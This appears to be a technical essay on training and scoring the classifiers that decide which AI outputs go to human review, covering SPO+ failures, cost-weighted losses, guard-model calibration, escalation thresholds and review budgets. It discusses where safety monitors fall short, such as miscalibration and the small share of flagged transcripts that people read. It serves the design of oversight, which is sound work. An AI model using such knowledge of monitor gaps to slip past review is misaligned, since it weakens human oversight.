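The expected cost of reviewing an output is r − peh higher than that of releasing it. This difference is linear in p, so p is the only part of the uncertainty that matters. If a classifier's scores are the true probabilities given the text it reads, comparing them with r/(eh) gives the lowest expected cost that any rule based on the same text could achieve. Decision-focused training can therefore help only when the scores differ from the true probabilities.

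Harms also differ in size, so the operator needs to know the expected harm, not just the probability of harm. An output with a 2% chance of a harm of size 10 isn't worth a review that costs 1, but an output with a 0.5% chance of a harm of size 1,000 is. The problem is still linear, so the operator needs to know only the expected harm.

With fixed prices, predict-then-optimise is ordinary classifier training. The squared error of a predicted cost is (eh)² times that of the predicted probability, so training on either leads to the same model. *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan, 2020) bounds the avoidable cost in terms of the squared error. For a yes-or-no decision, the bound means that the avoidable cost per output is never more than the root-mean-square error in the predicted cost.

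The bound is weak when harm is rare. Suppose the probabilities in the running example are typically off by a tenth of a percentage point. The predicted costs are then off by 0.1, and the bound allows an avoidable cost of 100,000 a day, which equals the total cost of flagging nothing. The actual loss would usually be much smaller, because only errors that move an output across the threshold add to it.

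### What SPO+ does with this decision

The SPO+ loss is a natural one to try first when training a safety classifier to make good review decisions. However, its consistency proof assumes symmetric costs, and review costs are extremely asymmetric. For a yes-or-no decision, the definition of SPO+ is simple enough to work out what happens when that assumption fails.

Let w be 1 for a review and 0 for a release, and let c be the extra cost of reviewing. With the running example's prices, c is 1 for a harmless output and −99 for a harmful one. The model predicts ĉ, and the operator reviews the output if ĉ is negative. Substituting these values into the SPO+ formula gives

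- (2ĉ + 99)⁺ for a harmful output
- (1 − 2ĉ)⁺ for a harmless output,

where x⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Both are hinge losses, which are zero on one side of a point and rise in a straight line on the other.

Now take an output that is harmful with probability p, and a model flexible enough to predict any number for it. The average loss is

p(2ĉ + 99)⁺ + (1 − p)(1 − 2ĉ)⁺.

When ĉ is between −49.5 and 0.5, both hinges are above zero, and raising ĉ by 1 changes the average loss by 2p − 2(1 − p). If p is below 1/2, the loss is lowest at ĉ = 0.5, which is positive, so the operator releases the output. If p is above 1/2, the loss is lowest at ĉ = −49.5, which is negative, so the operator reviews it. A model that minimises SPO+ therefore sends an output to review only if the output is more likely than not to be harmful, although the right threshold is a 1% probability of harm.

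A model that makes the wrong decision can have a lower average SPO+ loss than one that makes the right decision. For example, releasing an output with a 10% chance of being harmful costs 10 on average and reviewing it costs 1, so it should be reviewed. The true average of c is −9. A model that predicted −9 would review the output but have an average SPO+ loss of 25.2, while a model that predicted 0.5 would release it and have an average loss of only 10.

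The costs enter the formula in the wrong place. The 99 and the 1 determine where each hinge bends, but both hinges have a slope of 2, so during training the gradient on the prediction is no larger for a missed harm than for a needless review.

The lowest average SPO+ loss an output can have is 100 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the chance that the likelier label is wrong. Minimising SPO+ therefore amounts to maximising accuracy. Only 15.3% of B's flags are correct, so a model trained with SPO+ whose only input is whether B flagged an output would release everything. This would cost 100,000 a day, compared with 15,895 for reviewing the outputs B flags. If the model used A's flags instead, 54.6% of which are correct, it would review the flagged outputs. The total SPO+ loss would be 89,950 with A and 100,000 with B, which again ranks A above B.

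Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan show more generally that, for a decision between two options, the prediction that minimises SPO+ has the same sign as the median cost, whereas the best decision depends on the sign of the mean. In the review problem, the mean of c is 1 − 100p, which is negative when p is above 1%, but the median is negative only when p is above 50%.

Symmetry is the condition that matters here, because symmetric costs have the same mean and median, so the fault can't arise. A cost with only two possible values also breaks the condition that costs vary continuously, but adding a little random noise to the costs would fix that and leave the 50% threshold almost unchanged. The fault also can't arise when c is always −1 or +1, because the mean and median then have the same sign. This happens when catching a harmful output is worth exactly two reviews, and SPO+ then becomes the ordinary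 hinge loss used in support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier.

Adding a third option, such as blocking the output, could cause a different problem. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan study a choice among several classes in which all mistakes are equally bad. If no class has a probability above 1/2, a model can minimize SPO+ by predicting the same cost for every class, so its predictions don't identify the most likely one. SPO+ performed poorly in their simulations of this problem, and they conclude that a loss's consistency matters at least as much as whether it uses information about the decision.

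This applies to a model that can fit any pattern. A simpler model trained with SPO+ might happen to make better review decisions, but more data and a larger network, which normally help, would move it towards the wrong threshold.

### Losses that put the cost in the right place

The remedy is to multiply the loss by the price of the mistake. Scott (2011), in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*, studies losses of this kind. Let t be the model's score, with a review whenever t is positive. The cost-weighted hinge loss is

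- 99 × (1 − t)⁺ for a harmful output
- 1 × (1 + t)⁺ for a harmless output.

When t is between −1 and 1, raising it by 1 subtracts 99p from the average loss and adds 1 − p. The loss therefore falls as t rises exactly when p is above 1%, which is the right threshold.

Scott's example is a charity deciding whom to write to. Each letter costs $0.32, and the charity doesn't know in advance who will donate or how much. A letter corresponds to a review, and a donation corresponds to the harm the review prevents. Scott proves that with the cost-weighted hinge loss, the avoidable decision cost is never more than the amount by which the surrogate loss exceeds its minimum. Cost-weighted versions of the logistic, exponential and squared losses are also consistent, as long as very large costs aren't too common among similar examples. This condition could fail for AI outputs if a few harms are enormous,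 but capping h would satisfy it.

The WISE loss that Wan and Liu proposed in 2026 also avoids the fault. For a yes-or-no decision, it becomes 99(ĉ + 1)² for a harmful output and (ĉ − 1)² for a harmless one. This is the cost-weighted squared loss that Scott's results already covered. The best prediction is (1 − 100p)/(1 + 98p), which turns negative when p rises above 1%. Unweighted squared error on the costs also gives the right threshold.

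The choice among these losses affects whether the operator can recover p, the probability of harm, from the score. The best score under the weighted logistic loss is log(99p/(1 − p)), so the operator can solve for p. With the weighted hinge loss, the best score is always 1 or −1, which gives the decision but not p.

An older way to get the same effect is to change the mix of training examples. By Elkan's formula, multiplying the number of harmless examples by p\*/(1 − p\*) makes a method that normally uses a threshold of 50% behave as if the threshold were p\*. For a threshold of 1% the factor is 1/99, so a training set with 999,000 harmless outputs would keep about 10,100 of them. However, Elkan argues that rebalancing makes little difference to the classifiers produced by two methods common at the time, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

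*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* recommends weighting the training loss by cost instead, at least for imperfect models. It agrees that training for probabilities and then applying the threshold works if the model family contains the true relationship and there is enough data. If the model is misspecified, this approach is no longer the best, and the best model changes with the ratio of the costs. The paper's reasoning is essentially the general argument for decision-focused learning, that if a model can't be accurate everywhere, it should be accurate near the threshold.

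Weighting doesn't guarantee this, though. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) proves that minimising a cost-weighted loss over linear models can fail to find the linear model with the lowest cost. In the experiments in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), cost-weighted training cut the cost by 14.5% on one real dataset, raised it by 6.6% on another, and had a negligible effect on two more. One of those two was Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, which is the closest of the four to the review of AI outputs. The largest reduction, 20%, came on artificial data whose costs were easy to predict from the inputs. The paper tentatively suggests that weighting helps to the extent that a model can predict which examples have high costs.

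### What miscalibration costs

The rule p > r/(eh) needs a probability, but a miscalibrated classifier's scores aren't accurate probabilities. The error affects the decision only when it moves the score across the threshold r/(eh). If an output with a 40% chance of being harmful gets a score of 95%, the 55-point error doesn't change the decision, because the output goes to review either way. If an output with a 5% chance of being harmful gets a score of 0.5%, the error is only 4.5 points, but the system releases the output, causing an average harm of 5 when a review would have cost 1.

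Scores that are too low can also have very different consequences from scores that are too high. Suppose every score is one percentage point too low. The effective threshold is then 2%, and the operator releases outputs whose real chance of harm is between 1% and 2%, losing at most 1 on each. If every score is instead slightly more than one point too high, every score is above the threshold and the operator reviews every output. The loss is then 1,000,000 a day, ten times the loss from flagging nothing.

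A difference in base rates causes a much larger error, but it is easy to correct. If the classifier in the running example is calibrated on a benchmark where half of the outputs are harmful, a formula that Elkan derives puts the right cut-off on its raw scores at about 91%. An operator who used 1% instead would pay to review outputs whose real chance of harm is as low as one in 99,000.

Elkan also considers scores that are poor probabilities but still put the examples in roughly the right order, as was typical of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple method popular at the time. For these, Elkan recommends choosing a threshold on the raw score by experiment. This takes little effort but requires enough labelled examples near the threshold, which an operator may not have because harmful outputs are so rare.

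### How well calibrated guard models have been

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured average calibration errors as high as 28.5%, but the errors varied widely between datasets. Llama-Guard, Meta's first guard model, had an error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. The second set consisted of harmful requests, so a guard could be confidently wrong only by calling a harmful request safe, which is the more serious kind of error when the threshold is 1%.

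The error also varied with the model whose replies the guard was checking. Llama-Guard's error was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from a model named Solar. A company that calibrates a guard on one model's replies can't assume the guard will still be calibrated on replies from the next release.

Liu and colleagues tested ways to correct the guard's scores without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before turning them into a probability, and a constant above 1 makes the guard less confident. Contextual calibration measures the guard's bias towards one label when the input has no content, then corrects for it. This method needs no labelled examples. It worked better than temperature scaling for prompts, but worse for replies.

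Neither method changes the order in which a guard ranks outputs, since each applies the same increasing function to every score. With a temperature of 2, for example, a score of 0.01% becomes about 1%, so reviewing every output with a raw score above 0.01% leads to the same decisions as rescaling the scores and reviewing every output above about 1%. For a single guard with fixed costs, rescaling is therefore just another way of choosing the threshold. It is more useful when the costs change, because the operator can then calculate the new threshold instead of searching for it.

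Expected calibration error is a rough guide to review decisions because it averages over all predictions, while decision loss depends on predictions near the review threshold. A "safe" prediction with 99% confidence implies a 1% chance that the output is unsafe, which is exactly the threshold, so the guards' usual overconfidence falls in the range where the decision changes. An average over the whole 90–100% confidence bin can't separate outputs that should be reviewed from those that shouldn't.

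### The thresholds that language models use

More recent measurements are available for general-purpose language models that decide for themselves when to involve a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study a model that makes a prediction and then either acts on it or passes the case to a human. Escalating costs c_l in human labour, and acting on a wrong prediction costs c_w. They prove that a perfectly calibrated model should escalate when its probability of being right is below

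1 − c_l/c_w.

This is the review rule with r = c_l, h = c_w and a human who is always right. The model should escalate when its probability of being wrong is above c_l/c_w. The paper also proves that if a model's probabilities are all too high or too low by the same amount, the expected cost rises with the size of that error.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models behave this way, using four sets of recorded human decisions: hotel bookings, loan applications, film ratings, and crowdworkers' toxicity ratings of Wikipedia comments. Each model read a case and a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple rule on such cases, such as 91%. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. They fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different accuracy levels and took the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time as its implicit threshold.

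The last column below is the ratio c_w/c_l at which that threshold would be correct, which follows from their formula.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
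| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right. The models had no information about costs in these runs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. The problem is that they vary widely, and neither a model's size nor its family predicts them. In the running example, where a missed harm costs as much as 100 reviews, the right threshold would be 99%, but GPT-5-mini would act on predictions that have almost a 50% chance of being wrong. A monitor that outputs only "flag" or "don't flag" presumably also has an implicit threshold, which its operator can't adjust as easily as a cut-off on a score.

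DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated each model's belief about its own accuracy. They removed the sentence about the rule and inferred the belief from how often the model then escalated. By this estimate, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated belief of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%. But its estimated belief was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment. This indirect method assumes that a model escalates for the same reasons with and without the sentence.

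The researchers then told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted how often each model chose the option with the lower loss.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
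| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen3.5-9B little unless it could also reason at length before answering. Fine-tuning worked much better. The training examples showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The fine-tuned model made the lower-cost choice almost every time, including on the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

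That success covers only the arithmetic, which is the easier half of the problem, because the prompt supplied the probability. When the accuracy figure was removed from the prompt, the model made up its own, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact probability matters most, the share was between 48% and 68%. In reviewing AI outputs, too, comparing a probability with r/(eh) takes one line of code, and nearly all of the difficulty is in getting an accurate enough probability.

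## How should a classifier be scored when the costs are uncertain or several teams use it?

The review threshold r/(eh) depends on h, the cost of releasing a harmful output. Many people would object that nobody can put a number on h, because that would require deciding how many reviews it is worth doing to stop one person from getting help with a weapon. If people can't agree on h, they can't write down a single decision loss.

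An operator who is unsure of the costs still has to weigh them, because any threshold for review implies how bad a missed harm is compared with an unnecessary review. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that if nobody knows whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low, a model that reports such risks can't guide a decision. They ask doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who answers ten has a threshold of 10%.

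A range of answers is also enough to score a classifier. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery that ranged from 5% to 40%. Researchers can average the decision loss over a range like this.

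An operator who is only unsure about h can use the expected harm instead of averaging over thresholds. If h is equally likely to be 50 or 200 times the cost of a review, its expected value is 125 times that cost, so the threshold is 1/125, or 0.8%, if reviewers catch everything. Averaging over thresholds is for cases where the threshold itself will vary because teams disagree, the company will settle on a value later, or some harms are worse than others.

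### Averaging over thresholds

Let t be the threshold r/(eh). The decision loss is r for a needless review and eh − r for a missed harm. Dividing both by eh gives t and 1 − t, measured in units of the value of catching one harmful output. At a threshold of 1%, the loss is 0.01 for a false alarm and 0.99 for a miss.

Now take an output with score s, which goes to review whenever s is above t. If the output is harmless, it causes a false alarm at every threshold below s. If it is harmful, it causes a miss at every threshold above s. Adding up the losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

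- ∫₀ˢ t dt = s²/2 for a harmless output
- ∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²/2 for a harmful output.

If y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, both results equal (y − s)²/2. The average of (y − s)² over all outputs is the Brier score, a measure from 1950 first used for weather forecasts. The average decision loss is therefore half the Brier score when every threshold counts equally.

Other weights give other scores. If threshold t has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), the totals become

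- ∫₀ˢ 1/(1 − t) dt = −log(1 − s) for a harmless output
- ∫ₛ¹ 1/t dt = −log s for a harmful output.

This is log loss, which most modern classifiers minimise in training.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Building on work from the 1960s and 1970s, Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that any set of non-negative weights on the thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. Schervish also proved that, apart from some odd cases, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events comes from such a set.

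So choosing a score means choosing which decisions matter. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the weight on a threshold should be the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes. Dividing by eh assumes that the value of a catch is fixed and the cost of a review varies, but an AI company probably knows what a review costs and is unsure about the harm. If r is fixed, the stakes are r/t, so a threshold of 0.5% should get four times the weight of an equally likely threshold of 2%.

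Changing the weights can reverse the classifiers' ranking. Suppose the two classifiers in the running example report calibrated probabilities. A assigns a probability of 54.6% to the outputs it flags and 0.04% to the rest, while B assigns 15.3% and 0.01%. The table shows their total losses over a day's million outputs, where lower is better. The last column is for a model that assigns every output the base rate of 0.1%.

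| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Base rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Brier) | 672 | 863 | 999 |
| Log loss | 4,287 | 3,539 | 7,907 |
| Average decision loss, thresholds 0.5% to 2% | 401 | 161 | 988 |

Classifier A has the better Brier score and classifier B has the better log loss, although both are perfectly calibrated. B leads to better decisions at thresholds below about 6.3%, and A leads to better decisions from there up to 54.6%. The Brier score gives the second range almost eight times the weight of the first. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such disagreements between proper scoring rules are fairly common in practice.

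### Rare harms and the clipped Brier score

The last row of the table uses thresholds from 0.5% to 2%, which correspond to a harm worth 200 to 50 reviews. The Brier score averages over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, so only 1.5% of its weight is on this range. The rest is on thresholds that nobody in this example would use, including the 50% threshold that accuracy uses.

Log loss is a better match than the Brier score, but still not a close one. It gives thresholds from 0.5% to 2% about as much weight as thresholds from 50% to 80%, whereas the Brier score gives the lower range a twentieth of the weight of the higher one. But log loss puts a lot of weight on extremely low thresholds. Levinstein's example is the chance of a house burning down. The difference between 1% and 0.01% affects how much insurance to buy, while the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has no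 practical effect. Log loss gives a tenfold range of thresholds about the same weight in both cases.

AUC is also an average of this kind. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC reflects the decision loss averaged over thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how often the classifier gives that score. Nearly all of B's scores are 0.01%, so its AUC mostly reflects a threshold at which one catch is worth 10,000 reviews. A's AUC mostly reflects a threshold at which one catch is worth 2,500 reviews. AUC therefore scores the two classifiers using different values for catching the same harm, and the operator chose neither value.

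The obvious remedy is to average over the plausible thresholds only. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that this takes no more than two Brier score calculations. For thresholds between a and b, clip each score to that range, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b. Do the same to the labels. Then

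average decision loss = [mean of (y − clipped s)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] / (2(b − a)).

With a range of 0.5% to 2%, a score of 90% becomes 2% and a score of 0.04% becomes 0.5%. The second mean is what a perfect classifier would get, so subtracting it makes that classifier's loss zero. Flores and colleagues leave the 2 out of their main formula, although it appears in their proof. This doubles every score but doesn't change any ranking. They also derive a clipped log loss, which gives equal weight to equal steps in the log-odds of the threshold.

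Clipping removes information about how far a probability lies outside the range. The clipped Brier score is the same whether the classifier gives a harmful output a probability of 3% or 90%, because the output goes to review either way. It is still a proper scoring rule, but true probabilities are no longer the only ones that get the best score. An operator who also blocks outputs above 90% without review would have to score that decision separately.

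Zhu, Zheng and Chan (*Weighted Brier Score*, 2024) prefer to weight thresholds with a smooth curve rather than a range with hard edges. They suggest a curve that peaks at a threshold of 1/8 for a population in which a missed case is typically about seven times as bad as a false alarm. The curve can be broader the more patients differ. Flores and colleagues object that experts can usually say which thresholds would be unreasonable but have no good way to choose the curve's spread. Their objection seems right for AI outputs too, where even the endpoints of a range would be hard to agree on.

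Flores and colleagues tested the clipped scores on data about breast cancer, which is rare enough for doctors to use thresholds as low as those in the running example. Guidelines differ on whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two logistic regressions, an ordinary XGBoost model (which combines many decision trees) and an XGBoost model modified in training to use a threshold of 2%. The modified model had a much worse Brier score than the ordinary one, 0.0415 against 0.0263. But on thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its clipped Brier score was 18% better (lower) than those of the other three, which tied. This gives some support to training with the decision in mind, but none of the other models was recalibrated, so the comparison doesn't show whether recalibration, which takes less work, would have done as well.

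### Decision curves and the dispute over the Brier score

Medical researchers reached similar conclusions by another route. Vickers and Elkin proposed a method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) that plots a model's net benefit at each threshold:

net benefit = share of cases that are true positives − share that are false positives × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) converts false positives into the number of true positives that would offset them. At a threshold of 1%, 99 false positives offset one true positive. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 real cases in every 100 people with no false positives.

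For the running example, the net benefit per million outputs is:

| Threshold | Classifier A | Classifier B | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 597 | 875 | −4,020 |
| 1% | 595 | 850 | −9,091 |
| 2% | 590 | 798 | −19,388 |
| 5% | 574 | 637 | −51,579 |
| 10% | 545 | 345 | −110,000 |

Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. A team that can't agree on a threshold can still agree on B, as long as everyone's threshold is below about 6%. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. Averaging is needed only if the net benefit curves cross within that range.

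Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, used net benefit to criticise the Brier score. They imagined a cancer that has spread in 20% of patients, where missing the spread is far worse than operating unnecessarily. One test catches 95% of the cases of spread but wrongly flags half of the other patients. A second test catches only 50% of the cases but wrongly flags just 5% of the other patients. If a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0, the second test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41 (lower is better). But at a threshold of 5%, the first test has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. Operating on everyone also has a higher net benefit than the second test, 0.158, although its Brier score of 0.80 is the worst of the three.

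Assel and colleagues found the same problem with miscalibrated models. A model that overestimated the risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it, but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. They concluded that nobody should use the Brier score to decide whether a test is fit for clinical use. They did not object to it as a general measure of prediction quality, and said they used it themselves in the early stages of building models. They left open whether a version that took costs into account would do better.

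The dispute mostly disappears once both measures are in the same units. With π for the base rate, the decision loss at threshold t is

loss(t) = (1 − t) × (π − net benefit(t)).

At any one threshold, net benefit and decision loss rank classifiers in the same order. Assel and colleagues compared net benefit at thresholds of 5% to 20% with the Brier score, which averages over thresholds from 0 to 100%. The two measures ranked the tests differently because they covered different ranges. When Flores and colleagues reran the simulation with the Brier score restricted to thresholds of 5% to 20%, the sensitive test did better, scoring 0.12 against 0.18 (lower is better).

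In their rerun, the model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score (0.17) than the one labelled "underestimating risk" (0.15). With a million simulated patients, that shouldn't happen if the labels are right. The result for the two tests doesn't depend on those labels, though, and is easy to confirm by hand.

Flores and colleagues still prefer averaging the decision loss to averaging net benefit, because net benefit holds the value of a true positive fixed even when people disagree about how burdensome the treatment is. The choice hardly matters for AI review, because at thresholds below 2% the factor 1 − t is between 0.98 and 1, which makes the two averages almost interchangeable.

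### What researchers report

Few machine learning papers use any of these scores. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among the papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score or log loss. A check by a stronger model supported the main findings, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

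The guard-model papers that report accuracy or F1 are therefore following the custom of their field. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on whether true probabilities get the best score, and on whether the measure either handles the costs of mistakes correctly or leaves them out entirely. F1 was the only measure that failed both tests. They also criticise targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the threshold needed to reach them can vary widely between settings, regardless of the cost of a miss.

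### One classifier for several teams

Uncertain costs are also a reason not to train a classifier for a single decision. Suppose a security team would read 200 transcripts to catch one attack, while a team that handles rude replies would read only 10 to catch one. Both teams could use the same calibrated probabilities, with the first reviewing every output above 0.5% and the second every output above 10%. A classifier trained with a cost-weighted hinge loss for the first team would show only whether an output is above or below 0.5%, so the second team couldn't use it to pick out the outputs above 10%. The company would also have to retrain it if the costs changed.

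The shared probabilities have to be calibrated and about as informative as those from a classifier built for each team. A model that gives every output the base rate of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, but both teams would release everything if they used it.

*Omnipredictors* (2021) turned this requirement into a definition. Take a set of losses, one for each possible user, and a class C of rival decision rules. An omnipredictor is a single predictor f such that, for every loss in the set,

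average loss using f ≤ average loss of the best rule in C + ε,

where ε is a small allowance. Each user converts f's probabilities into decisions with a simple function that needs no further data, which for review is just a comparison with the team's threshold. The paper shows that such predictors exist for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. The review loss qualifies, because it is a straight line in the chance that the system sends an output to review.

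Training an omnipredictor takes more than ordinary accuracy. In the original method, the learning algorithm must be able to find a rule in C that does slightly better than chance whenever some rule in C does well. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes a later method that requires calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means roughly that no rule in C is correlated with the predictor's remaining errors. The guarantee is only relative to the rules in C, so if C contains only simple rules, a team could still do better by training a large model for its own decision.

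The allowance ε is also a serious problem when harm is rare. If catching one harm is worth 1, flagging nothing in the running example loses only 0.001 per output. An omnipredictor with an ε of 0.001 could therefore be no better than no classifier, and a useful ε would have to be perhaps a tenth of that or less. Errors in estimates like these usually shrink with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so an ε of 0.0001 could take something like 100 million labels. Real classifiers often do much better than such worst-case bounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

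A more modest result, about an old recalibration method called pool adjacent violators, is more useful in practice. The method sorts labelled outputs by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher rate of harm. If six outputs in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the third and fourth and gives each a 50% probability of harm. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes this method as an omnipredictor when compared with all other ways of rescaling the scores without changing their order. For each team, the recalibrated scores are then about as good as a cut-off chosen by experiment for that team alone. The company can therefore calibrate once instead of searching for a cut-off for each team, as long as it has enough labelled outputs near each team's threshold.

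In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) study a forecaster who makes predictions one at a time for users with unknown costs. They prove that optimising a single score, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee good results for every user. Their measure, U-calibration error, is the largest excess loss that any user with bounded costs could suffer, compared with applying the best single decision to every case. For review, this compares the classifier with reviewing everything or reviewing nothing, which is a weak standard.

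They give an algorithm whose error over T forecasts grows in proportion to √T. Ignoring a constant factor, the error bound for a day's million outputs is 1,000, about the same as the loss from missing every harmful output that day. After 100 days the bound is 10,000, compared with 100,000 harmful outputs, so the guarantee starts to be useful. But the algorithm needs the true label after every forecast, and a review team learns the label only for the few outputs it reads.

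The problem gets harder when the classifier also predicts which kind of harm an output contains. Suppose it gives probabilities, rounded to the nearest 10%, to ten kinds of harm and to "harmless". There are 184,756 possible sets of probabilities, and checking full calibration means comparing each set with how often each category occurred among the outputs that received it. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a weaker goal called decision calibration. It requires only that, for users who choose among a limited number of actions, the expected loss calculated from the predictions matches the actual average loss. The number of labelled examples needed then grows much more slowly with the number of categories, and the method improved decisions in tests on images of skin lesions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computing time can still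 be prohibitive with many categories, even when users choose between only two actions, such as review and release.

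## What changes when reviewers can read only a fixed number of outputs?

The decision losses so far assume that someone reads every output above the threshold, but review teams often can't. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic read about one in every 2,000 transcripts that the monitors flag. At that ratio, the order in which reviewers read the flagged transcripts matters much more than the threshold used to flag them.

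### The top K outputs

Suppose reviewers can read at most K of the outputs waiting for them. Output i is harmful with probability pᵢ, and releasing it if it is harmful costs hᵢ. A review costs r and catches a share e of harmful outputs, so the harm it is expected to prevent is

vᵢ = pᵢ × e × hᵢ.

Let xᵢ be 1 if a person reviews output i and 0 if nobody does. The operator wants to minimise

Σ pᵢhᵢ − Σ vᵢxᵢ + r Σ xᵢ, with Σ xᵢ no greater than K.

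The first sum is the expected harm with no reviews, which doesn't depend on which outputs are reviewed. The operator therefore needs to maximize the total of vᵢ − r over the reviewed outputs. If every review costs the same, the best policy is to rank the outputs by vᵢ and review the top K, stopping early if vᵢ falls below r. Any other set of K outputs includes one that ranks below an output it leaves out, and swapping the two would prevent more harm with the same number of reviews.

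If some reviews take longer than others, the operator should rank outputs by the harm prevented per minute of review. A transcript that takes 40 minutes to read and prevents a harm of 20 then ranks below a chat reply that takes one minute and prevents a harm of 1. This ranking is very nearly optimal as long as no single review takes up much of the day. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar measure at Facebook, also called review value. It compares the bad experiences that a review prevents with the effort of reviewing, and the aim is to maximise the total for a fixed amount of reviewer time.

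### The price of one more review

To rank outputs, the operator needs the whole batch, whereas a threshold works on one output at a time. A Lagrange multiplier turns the ranking into a threshold. Instead of forbidding more than K reviews, the operator adds an extra price λ to each one and maximises

Σ (vᵢ − r − λ)xᵢ.

Each output is now a separate decision again, and the operator should review it if vᵢ is greater than r + λ. For harms of equal size h, this means reviewing when

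p > (r + λ)/(eh).

If more than K outputs pass this test, λ is too low, and the operator raises it until only K pass. If K or fewer pass when λ is zero, capacity isn't a constraint and the threshold is r/(eh), as before.

The running example's prices are r = 1 and eh = 100. If the team can read 2,000 outputs a day, the output ranked 2,000th on a normal day might have an 8% chance of being harmful. The next output would have about the same chance, so reviewing it would prevent an expected harm of about 8 at a cost of 1. The price λ is the difference, 7, which raises the threshold from 1% to 8%. If traffic doubles and the mix of outputs stays the same, twice as many outputs are above 8%, and the threshold has to rise until only 2,000 pass. On a quiet night, the threshold might fall to 1%, with λ at zero. A fixed 8% threshold would give the team too much to read when traffic doubles and too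 little on the quiet night.

In this example, the price also means that an extra reviewer is worth hiring if each additional review costs less than 8 in total.

### When calibration stops mattering, and when it starts again

If all harms are equally bad and the team always reviews K outputs, only the order of the scores matters. Squaring every score, or rescaling it with a temperature, leaves the same K outputs at the top. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) makes the same point about any fixed review budget. Under these conditions, the large calibration errors that Liu and colleagues measured in guard models would not matter if the guards still ranked outputs well.

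Calibration matters again when harms differ in size. Suppose reviewers can read only one of two outputs. The first has a 2% chance of a harm of size 1,000, and the second has a 30% chance of a harm of size 50. Their expected harms are 20 and 15, so reviewers should read the first. A classifier that reported the square of each probability would still rank the outputs correctly by probability, but the expected harms calculated from its scores would be 0.4 and 4.5, and reviewers would read the second output instead.

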